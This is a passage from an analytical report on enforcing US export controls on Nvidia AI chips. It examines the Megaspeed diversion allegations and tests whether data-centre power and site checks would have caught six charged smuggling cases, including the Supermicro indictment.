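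BIS has also tried approving facilities in advance. In 2024 it opened its validated end-user programme to data centres abroad, so that an approved operator could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Operators had to describe their security and customers, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Officials can therefore examine the site before and after the chips arrive, rather than relying on an attestation alone.

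The programme's present status is less clear. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, reorganised the programme. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. If a buyer claims to be a validated end user, the supplier should ask BIS whether the approval is still valid and which sites it covers.

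### The industry's objections

Companies complain that these checks cost money, delay honest customers and expose confidential information. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that under the November licensing rule, customers who had already passed proper screening faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the rule could lead to a whole region being vilified. Morgan Lewis argues on behalf of data centres that they are not the police and that many of their judgements about risk will inevitably be wrong.

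Cost is a weak reason to skip inspections on a large order. At the top of the estimates above, the staged procedure's one visit and four counts would cost about $100,000, or less than 0.1% of a $120 million order. The penalties for failing to check can be far higher. Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter paid $140 million over violations that it had "reason to know" about.

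Delay is a stronger objection. Suppose the counts hold up the second shipment by two weeks and the third by four. If the buyer could have rented out every chip immediately at September's rate of $3.28 an hour, it would lose about $2.6 million, or 2% of the order's price. The real loss would be smaller, because installing 300 servers takes more than a day. The supplier can reduce it further by checking the documents while the servers are being built and sending its inspector as soon as each batch is running.

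Confidentiality is easier to deal with. The supplier needs to know the site's address, the reserved power, and the lease dates, but not the rent. A landlord can black out the rest of the lease or confirm these facts in a short letter. If a buyer wants to keep its customers' identities from the supplier, an auditor can read its customer contracts and report only whether they are genuine.

These replies work less well for small orders. A $20,000 visit adds 0.6% to the price of 64 chips, and a start-up may have no staff to spare for an inspection. For an order of that size, a supplier could reasonably accept a lease and a phone call to the host. But as Grunewald and Fist note, smugglers can combine many small orders into one large cluster in China. Nvidia or the server maker would therefore have to keep a running total of each buyer's orders and send someone to inspect the facility once the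 total became large.

Companies may object less to a check if passing it benefits them. Rudometkin said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped its customers get approved for chips. BIS could similarly decide licence applications faster when an independent auditor has already inspected the site.

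## What did infrastructure evidence show in the Megaspeed case?

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported far more Nvidia chips than its known data centres had the power to run. The public evidence does not establish where the rest went. They may be in warehouses or at sites that outsiders haven't identified, and some may be in China.

No court has ruled on the case. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) mentioned no charges against Megaspeed in a joint statement about their investigation on 16 November. They confirmed that Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024 and that the Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation. Most other details, including the numbers of chips and megawatts, come from press investigations, mainly by Bloomberg and the New York Times. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia has said it found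 no evidence of diversion.

### A new partner with $5.7 million

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's findings, reports that 7Road sold Megaspeed to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023, that company sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

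Free Malaysia Today (2026) instead puts the approval within four days of Megaspeed's creation. Thairath Online's version fits the other dates better, because the company had existed for months by November. If that version is right, Nvidia either reviewed Megaspeed in four days or reviewed it under its previous owner. Nvidia can't have learned much about the new owner unless it knew a sale was coming.

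Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and later imported Nvidia hardware worth about 800 times that amount. It never publicly explained where the money came from. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to renting AI computing power. An honest neocloud could grow this way if its customers paid for the chips before they arrived.

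Megaspeed had a customer that could afford to pay for chips in advance. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, identifies the Chinese technology company Alibaba as its primary customer. Megaspeed leased Nvidia chips to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, which American rules generally permitted at the time. These leases make the size of Megaspeed's orders easier to believe. They also gave Alibaba a reason to want the chips to stay in Malaysia, where it could lawfully use them over a network. But a supplier should find out whether a customer that pays for chips in advance also controls the company that buys them.

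### Servers still in their crates

In 2024, Megaspeed committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year, Tom's Hardware reports. Its imports later averaged about $34,000 a chip in customs records, including a share of the server's value. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 59,000 chips, which would need about 77 MW. A supplier could have done this calculation in 2024 and asked Megaspeed which data centres had agreed to provide that much power.

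Some of the chips reached Megaspeed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) that summarises the New York Times investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* names the subsidiary as Aivres, a server maker. The letter also describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, where the few employees said they rarely saw Megaspeed's executives.

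US officials reportedly inspected a Malaysian data centre in late 2024 and found Megaspeed's servers still in crates. The servers had at least reached a data centre. Megaspeed might have been waiting for electricity, as Microsoft was a year later, or it might have been keeping the servers packed to send them elsewhere. The landlord could have told the inspectors whether Megaspeed's power was on. A second visit a few months later, using serial numbers recorded during the first, would have shown whether the same machines were running.

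### What the customs records can establish

By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 chips. MEXC's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a repost of an article about Bloomberg's investigation, attributes these figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives a range of $4.6–4.8 billion. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, which have always needed a licence for export to China.

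Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when American licensing rules for Southeast Asia were due to start. The government scrapped the rules before they took effect. If "most" means just over half by value, Megaspeed bought about $55 million of hardware a day in those weeks.

The deadline is one innocent explanation for why Megaspeed ordered more chips than it could house. A cloud company that expected to need a licence from mid-May had good reason to buy early and find space later. A company planning to divert chips would have had the same reason to hurry, so the timing does not show what Megaspeed planned to do with them.

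Customs records have several limits as evidence:

- They record goods crossing a border, but not whether anyone installed the chips or moved them within the country.
- A server that entered Malaysia and later went to Indonesia could appear in both countries' records, so the total may count some chips twice.
- The total leaves out anything that Megaspeed imported directly into Singapore or Thailand, where it also has companies.
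- A smuggler can send chips out under a false description or another company's name, so the lack of an export record under Megaspeed's name would prove little.

The records are still good evidence that the chips arrived, because an importer has little reason to declare billions of dollars of servers that don't exist.

### Comparing the chips with the power

If each chip needed about 1.3 kW, as an H100 does, 136,000 chips would have an IT load of about 175 MW. This estimate is too low for Megaspeed because Blackwells need about 1.8 kW each and network equipment adds about 11%.

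The press has identified two large leases. Bridge Data Centres, a Malaysian operator owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had set aside 68.4 MW for Megaspeed. DayOne, another operator, leased 18 MW to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). In the table, both figures are assumed to be IT power.

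| Assumption | Power for 136,000 chips | Chips that 68.4 MW would run | Chips that both leases would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip draws 1.3 kW | 175 MW | 53,000 | 66,000 |
| Half are Blackwells at 1.8 kW | 210 MW | 44,000 | 56,000 |
| Half are Blackwells, plus network equipment | 235 MW | 40,000 | 50,000 |

The two leases together would supply between 37% and 49% of the power needed. If the import figures are roughly right, Megaspeed must have had other sites, kept many chips in storage, or passed some on.

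Other sites existed. Nanos and colleagues followed what they call a massive buildout across Malaysia, although they couldn't get access to Megaspeed's cloud service to test it. Megaspeed also rented space in Indonesia. But the missing power is 90 to 150 MW, and Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, calls Bridge the company's largest site by far. Filling the gap would therefore take five to eight more leases the size of DayOne's. A company with that many leases could easily prove it by showing a supplier the contracts.

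Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties* reports that US officials also noticed the gap between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data-centre capacity. MEXC adds that the list of sites Nvidia gave Washington didn't match Megaspeed's public list or its private descriptions of its operations. In a 2024 presentation, Megaspeed told investors that it had built a very large cluster "in a specific area" but didn't name the location, which a supplier who saw the presentation should have asked for.

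### What Nvidia's visits found

Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites in Southeast Asia several times in 2025. It reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, according to inventory details it shared with US officials. The customs records imply at least 68,000. If Nvidia saw 5,000, at least 63,000 were somewhere else.

Separating the two generations of chips makes that result easier to understand. No more than 68,000 of Megaspeed's imports were older models, and the two known leases could run about 60,000 H100s with their network equipment. Free Malaysia Today reports that Nvidia saw "vast quantities" of AI servers at Bridge in autumn 2025. Megaspeed may therefore have had nearly enough room for its older chips but almost none for its Blackwells. This is an inference, since no published inventory breaks the chips down by site.

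Nvidia also inspected separate warehouses. A company official said these visits confirmed the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centres, a comparison that would have largely settled whether chips had been diverted.

Storing 63,000 chips is physically possible but would be very expensive. In boxed eight-chip servers, they would cover about 6,600 square metres unstacked, a little less than a football pitch. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's December 2025 report. Leaving 63,000 chips idle for six months would forgo about $550 million in revenue at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, well below what an older H100 earned in September 2026. An honest company might accept that cost if it had bought early to beat a deadline and its data halls were behind schedule,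 but it should then have construction contracts with dates.

Nvidia gave its fullest replies in late 2025:

- It had found no evidence of diversion.
- Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders, and its cloud services were allowed under the export rules.
- In mid-November, it said its visits had confirmed that the chips its partners shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be".
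- In mid-December, it said that it had identified "substantially" all the products sent to Megaspeed and would visit again.

The December statement is weaker than the November one because "substantially" could leave many chips unaccounted for. If Nvidia had found 95% of the chips, the remaining 6,800 would be worth about $230 million and would be nearly three times the number in the Chinese appliance company's order. If it had found 99%, about 1,400 would be missing. Nvidia could have resolved the doubt by publishing how many chips it had sold, how many its inspectors had matched by serial number, and how many they had seen only in boxes.

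Megaspeed replied by email that it was based in Singapore and followed the laws of all relevant countries, including US export controls. It declined to comment further and referred questions to Nvidia. After Bloomberg published its report, Megaspeed denied being involved in illegal chip deliveries and said the article could cause misunderstandings. Thairath Online notes that Bloomberg had found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

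The joint statement of November 2026 disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for its sales records. Nvidia could believe that no chips were missing and still stop selling as a precaution, but its reassurances in late 2025 concerned a customer it was no longer willing to supply.

The date also conflicts with the customs records, which reportedly include another batch of Blackwells in November 2025. A server maker or distributor might have delivered stock it bought before the ban, or Megaspeed might have moved its own servers between countries. If neither happened, a partner supplied Megaspeed despite Nvidia's decision. The serial numbers and invoices for that batch would show which explanation is right.

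### Losing the largest site

In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders that it had given all 68.4 MW set aside for Megaspeed to Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles. Bridge gave no reason. Bridge and Zenlayer declined to comment, and Megaspeed didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions. Nvidia declined to say whether it knew about the change or had visited recently.

The change is not evidence that Megaspeed diverted anything, because a landlord can have good commercial reasons to drop a tenant under investigation, particularly when the landlord is trying to borrow billions of dollars. But it is unclear where the servers went. Zenlayer may have taken them over in place, or Megaspeed may have moved them to another hall, stored them or sold them. "Set aside" could also mean that part of the space was never filled.

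Indonesian police also searched Megaspeed's local company in 2026, after the FBI asked them to trace the chips. They found server racks but no AI chips, according to a senior official quoted in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The racks looked as if nobody had ever unpacked or used them. A reporter who later visited the company's registered address, in a Jakarta office building, found that it wasn't on the tenant list and worked from another data-centre company's office. An officer there said Megaspeed also rented space in an industrial estate outside the city.

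Unused racks suggest that Megaspeed never ran chips at the site the police searched. They don't show that chips were delivered there and later removed. Megaspeed may have prepared the site for a delivery that it later cancelled, which would be reasonable once Nvidia stopped selling to it. Indonesian import records could show whether any servers had been imported for that address.

The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware probably went to Indonesia, and said investigators believe much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. This is the most direct claim of diversion in the case, but it comes from one unnamed person and is hard to reconcile with the number of servers Nvidia reportedly saw in Malaysia. It is also doubtful that private jets carried large volumes, because half of the 136,000 chips would weigh about 1,400 tonnes in their racks and a private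 jet carries a few tonnes at most. However, smugglers could greatly reduce the weight by removing the chips from the servers, or use jets for only a small part of the stock.

### Blackwells in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The evidence came from loan documents, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged hardware for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) bank loan and listed the serial number of a GB300 rack. The other, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

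Bloomberg used the rack's serial number and a public warranty database to trace it to its manufacturer (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*), the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that equipment in the data centre had passed through several hands. The data centre also had H200s, but these are weaker evidence of diversion because a licensed sale to China became possible in 2026.

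The loan documents are good evidence that restricted chips reached this building, because a borrower who invents collateral risks a fraud case. They are much weaker evidence of how many chips arrived. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, about 0.1% of the Blackwells that Megaspeed imported. At $50,000 a chip, the rack would be worth $3.6 million, a quarter of the loan, so Shuoyao probably pledged other equipment as well.

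They also do not establish that the rack ever belonged to Megaspeed. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", and Megaspeed denies improper conduct. Nvidia said that all its transactions complied with the laws in force at the time. Gigabyte could help answer this by checking who bought the rack with that serial number. If the buyer was a distributor, investigators could ask who bought the rack from it, and follow the sales until they reached either Megaspeed or someone with no connection to it.

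MEXC reports that investigators also found a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding, claimed to have staff in Southeast Asia, and advertised jobs near the Shanghai site that involved working on restricted Nvidia chips. A supplier could have found such advertisements with an ordinary web search in Chinese, if they were online when it reviewed an order.

### The blacklisting and the chip census

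On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). The others include Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS will review licence applications to supply the seven companies with a presumption of denial.

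BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS didn't say a diversion had occurred. The listing therefore requires a supplier to stop selling but doesn't establish where the chips are. The day after the listing, DayOne began telling its lenders that it was ending Speedmatrix's 18 MW lease.

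The listing also does not establish who controls Megaspeed. BIS gave "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The Cotton letter describes a chief executive living in Shanghai and other executives based mostly in China. Nvidia says Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. If Megaspeed did have a Chinese parent, its restricted chips needed licences even in Malaysia.

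Megaspeed has responded by hiring a US law firm to carry out a full inventory of its chips and review its export control compliance, as Cheong (2026) reported on 12 November in *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) quotes the company describing the inventory as a "comprehensive census".

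Such a count is feasible. If the 136,000 chips are in eight-chip servers, there are 17,000 servers, and ten people working separately, at five minutes per server, would finish in about a month. Servers in storage would take longer, because someone would have to unpack each one and switch it on before software could list its chips. With Bridge gone, DayOne's 18 MW could run only about 12,000 older chips, so the inspectors would have to find more than 120,000 elsewhere, including any that Zenlayer took over.

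Outsiders will learn more if the inspectors publish what they couldn't find. A law firm works for its client, who can usually keep the firm's findings confidential. If Megaspeed has the chips, it has good reason to let BIS or Nvidia check the list.

### What a supplier could have known at the time

The loss of the Bridge site, the Indonesian search, the Shanghai documents and the blacklisting all came to light after Megaspeed's last reported imports in November 2025, so judging earlier sales by them would be unfair. The table leaves them out and lists what a supplier could have known at each stage.

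| Date | What Megaspeed was getting | What was already knowable |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Nvidia partner status | A former subsidiary of a Chinese company, with a four-day-old owner and little cash |
| 2024 | A $2 billion purchase commitment | The chips would need about 77 MW |
| Late 2024 | Deliveries to Malaysia | US officials and the landlord could see servers in crates |
| April to mid-May 2025 | Most of its purchases | Orders were arriving faster than anyone could build data halls, and US authorities had already sought records |
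| November 2025 | Another batch of Blackwells | Nvidia had stopped sales in June, and the New York Times had reported the crates in October |

The purchases of April and May 2025 matter most because they were so large. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought records about Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). If Nvidia received that request at the time, it knew of official interest in Megaspeed months before these purchases.

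A request for records is not an accusation, and the government had not told Nvidia to stop selling. Suddenly refusing a customer can also alert it to an investigation. But Nvidia could have asked to see the customer's leases without mentioning the investigation, since any new company ordering this much hardware would expect the question.

Each server maker knew only its own orders, but Nvidia could have added them together. According to the Cotton letter, Megaspeed accounted for nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in 2024, so Nvidia could hardly have overlooked it.

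Alice Huang also had a personal relationship with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that he resigned over the matter on 12 November 2026 and that the board brought him back less than two weeks later. Whether the relationship influenced any sale is not publicly known. It would have been a conflict of interest during any review while it lasted, because employees may hesitate to block a customer who is close to their chief executive. An outside auditor reporting to the board could have avoided that problem.

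Before Nvidia's partners shipped the Blackwells, Nvidia could have asked Megaspeed to show contracts for about 135 MW of power, enough for 68,000 of those chips and their network equipment. If Megaspeed had only part of that power, the partners could have shipped only as many chips as that power could run.

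## Would the check have caught the smuggling that prosecutors have charged?

An infrastructure check would probably have exposed some of the smuggling schemes that prosecutors have charged, but the largest one allegedly got past it. In that case, the server maker Supermicro questioned a buyer's purchases and audited its stock, but prosecutors allege that two Supermicro managers helped the buyer fake the answers.

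This section applies the check to five American cases and one in Singapore. Hao Global, its owner, and a Supermicro contractor have pleaded guilty. The other information comes mainly from charging documents, which contain allegations rather than findings. The power estimates assume that each server holds eight H100s and needs about 11.3 kW, including its share of the network equipment. Where prosecutors give only a dollar value, the estimates also assume a price of $50,000 per chip.

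### A $170 million order that fell through

In October 2023, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta ordered 750 servers from a Californian computer maker for about $170 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. English claimed to represent a company in Thailand and certified that the servers were not going to China. The order included 600 servers with chips that needed a licence for export to China. Running those 600 would have taken nearly 7 MW.

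Prosecutors allege that English and two partners, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, used the Thai company only as a name on the paperwork. Months before the order, Kelly told English in a group chat that "they" needed more details about his company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier.

In January 2024, the server maker received more than $20 million in part payment, before a compliance review. English then asked it to copy Kelly and Zheng into the emails about the review. The server maker replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February, the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not, and the sale never went through.

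To stop this order, the chipmaker only had to look for the buyer before the servers shipped, not measure a data hall. A better-prepared group, with a leased hall and someone in Thailand to answer the phone, might have got further.

English allegedly returned to the same server maker in April 2024 with an order for 500 servers, this time in the name of a second Thai company. That deal failed too. A supplier that keeps records only by company name could miss a repeat attempt, so it should also record who placed each order. Prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2026, more than two years after the chipmaker's check.

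### Front companies in the United States

Three of the cases ran through American companies. A sale between American companies is not an export, so the seller may never ask for the end-user forms it would require from a buyer in Malaysia. The seller still can't legally go ahead if it knows the chips will leave the country illegally.

Prosecutors describe one such buyer in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, allegedly bought Nvidia chips and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, it never took part in a property deal. Two exports between October 2024 and January 2025 delivered 400 A100s. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

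Any seller could have seen that the company's name didn't match its order. A name proves little by itself, but BIS treats it as a red flag when a recipient's business doesn't require AI chips, and a property company should have had to explain why it wanted them.

Prosecutors charged Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company supplied chips to the group, as a member of the conspiracy. If the charge is true, a check by his own company would have been worthless, and whoever sold the chips to Raymond would have had to do it instead. That seller would have seen an electronics company placing modest orders. Even at the H100's higher power, 400 chips need less than 0.6 MW, so a reseller could plausibly have sold them all to one customer, and only that customer's name would have exposed the problem.

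The Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over about eight months. The scheme received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

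Prosecutors in the Hao Global case describe false shipping papers but no data centre. Chips worth $160 million would need about 4.5 MW of power. A seller who asked where Hao Global would run them should have received either an address or an admission that the company planned to resell them. If the company planned to resell them, the seller could have asked who the next customer was.

In a linked complaint, prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, of conspiring to smuggle chips. Gong's alleged associates obtained them through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for American customers, or for customers in countries where no licence was needed. The chips went to several warehouses in the United States, where workers relabelled them before export.

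If the seller had searched for the claimed customer, it might have found a real company with a data centre, so the paperwork could have looked sound. The seller would have learned more by asking that company whether it had ordered the chips, or by visiting the delivery address, where it would have found a warehouse.

Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. They allege that he helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to instruct them not to say that the chips were going to China. Gong and Yuan were both in custody when prosecutors announced the charges in December 2025.

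### Singapore's 917 servers

Singapore prosecutors have charged five people and six companies over servers made by Dell and Supermicro. Two of the companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

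The reported charges concern fraud and money laundering rather than breaches of export controls. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Shi Bingzhe, the latest defendant, faces 41 charges for consenting to fraud by false representation in the purchase of the servers. Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that one of the 41 is for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct. The four people charged earlier are all charged with fraud, three of them also with money laundering and the fourth with fraudulent trading.

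*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes preliminary findings that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and went on from Singapore to Malaysia. Where they went after that is a separate question from whether someone lied to get them.

The size of the purchases matters more for an infrastructure check. The average transaction was for 22 servers, which need about 0.25 MW. A buyer could find that much power in a corner of an ordinary colocation hall, so a seller who looked at each order separately might never have become suspicious. All 917 servers would need more than 10 MW, the size at which BIS advises extra scrutiny of a data centre.

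A running total would have raised the question well before the last purchase. The buyers would have needed 2.5 MW after ten average transactions and 5 MW after twenty. The seller could then have asked the two companies for leases covering everything they had bought so far.

Public accounts of the charges don't describe the buyers' premises or the questions Aperia asked. Fraud by false representation requires someone to have made a claim about the purchases, but without knowing what was claimed, we can't tell whether a lease or a visit would have disproved it.

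### What Supermicro checked

The March 2026 charges involve servers worth about $2.5 billion, roughly 16 times the value in the Hao Global case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names three defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the servers' manufacturer, sat on its board and led its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors don't name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms the company's connection to the case and notes that it is not a defendant.

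The buyer was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives what to order in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro shipped the servers to its own facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repackaged them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False records showed Company-1 as the end user.

At $50,000 a chip, $2.5 billion buys 50,000 chips, and a buyer would need about 70 MW of IT power to run them. Few companies have that much, and prosecutors allege that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use what it bought.

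The pace of the orders was also a warning sign. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Running those servers alone would take about 14 MW, which the buyer would have needed to find in roughly three weeks. As in the Megaspeed case, the 15 May licensing deadline gave honest buyers a reason to hurry too. Supermicro could have accepted the rush as legitimate and still asked when the power would be ready.

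According to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Chang then allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity. A false lease would have been useful only if someone might ask where the servers would go, so Supermicro's staff were probably asking about capacity or were expected to.

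The staff seem to have detected the warning sign but failed to get an honest explanation for it. The view quoted in Fortune (2026), that the compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme, therefore looks too harsh. Calling the landlords directly might have exposed the leases.

Prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers, including at a rented warehouse for Supermicro's audit in August 2025. They allegedly used some of the same replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Prosecutors don't disclose what either group of inspectors concluded, so the deception may have failed at one or both inspections.

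The goods were in storage during both inspections. An inspector who wanted to know whether Company-1 could use the servers would have asked to see them running in a data hall, or at least asked why they were still in a warehouse. An inspector could also have picked a machine at random and had it switched on. If every machine on display was a replica, testing one would have revealed a fake.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea covers four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

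On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth person to the case, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), this is the most direct link so far between Megaspeed and alleged illegal diversion. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and Shao is also a fugitive.

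### Sorting the cases

For each case, the table gives the earliest step that would probably have shown a seller that the buyer had no suitable facility. Paperwork includes business records, leases and a failed attempt to find the buyer. Prosecutors described these cases for other purposes, so the last column is partly a judgement.

| Case | Order | Declared use | Facility | What the seller asked | Latest reported status | What would have shown the problem |
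|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai orders | 750 servers for $170 million, then 500 more; neither sale completed | Use by Thai companies | None confirmed | Signed certificates and a compliance review; the chipmaker tried to verify the end user | Three people charged, March 2026 | Paperwork, and it did |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; two more exports stopped | Not described | None described | Not described; the supplier is a defendant | Four people charged, November 2025 | Paperwork, with an honest supplier |
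| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Not described | None described | Not described | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 | Probably paperwork |
| Gong and Yuan | Not given separately | Customers in the US or in countries needing no licence | Warehouses | Not described | Both charged and in custody, December 2025 | Probably only a visit, or a call to the named customer |
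| Singapore | 917 servers in 41 transactions | Not described | None described | Not described | Five people and six companies charged by November 2026 | Unclear |
| Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Company-1's own use | Rented warehouses and allegedly false leases | End-user records, holds and audits | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives, December 2026 | Inspectors visited, and the defendants allegedly staged replicas |

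Three of the six cases are in the paperwork group, which suggests that the cheapest checks are worth making even though a determined smuggler can beat them. Only one case probably needed a visit, but that is a weak reason to dismiss visits, because prosecutors did not describe the premises in the Singapore case and said very little about them in the Texas one.

Counting cases also understates what the check missed. If the Singapore servers cost $400,000 each, they were worth about $370 million, and the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would be more than four-fifths of the value that changed hands in these six cases. A seller who relied on paperwork might stop half the schemes but only a small share of the chips.

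### Why insiders defeat a seller's own check

A seller's check depends on the seller's own staff to notice a mismatch, collect evidence about it and decide whether to ship. An insider can interfere with each step. In the Supermicro case, Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Liaw and Chang also allegedly worked to get holds on shipments removed.

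Rank makes this easier, because a compliance officer who blocked Company-1's orders was obstructing a co-founder and board member responsible for winning business. Even without an explicit instruction, an employee in that position may settle for a lease that looks genuine. Keeping inspectors separate from the sales team helps much less against a director both departments defer to than against an ambitious salesperson.

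Insiders also have reasons other than bribes to help a buyer. In April 2025, Liaw allegedly texted Shao "Thank you so much" for "bringing big business!", according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). In July, Liaw urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly to gain early market share. A manager who believes the sale is good for the company may see the compliance department as an obstacle to work around.

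Knowing which buyers have failed checks is useful too. Supermicro's compliance staff put Megaspeed on hold in late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not be a customer because it couldn't pass the company's checks. In response, Liaw allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

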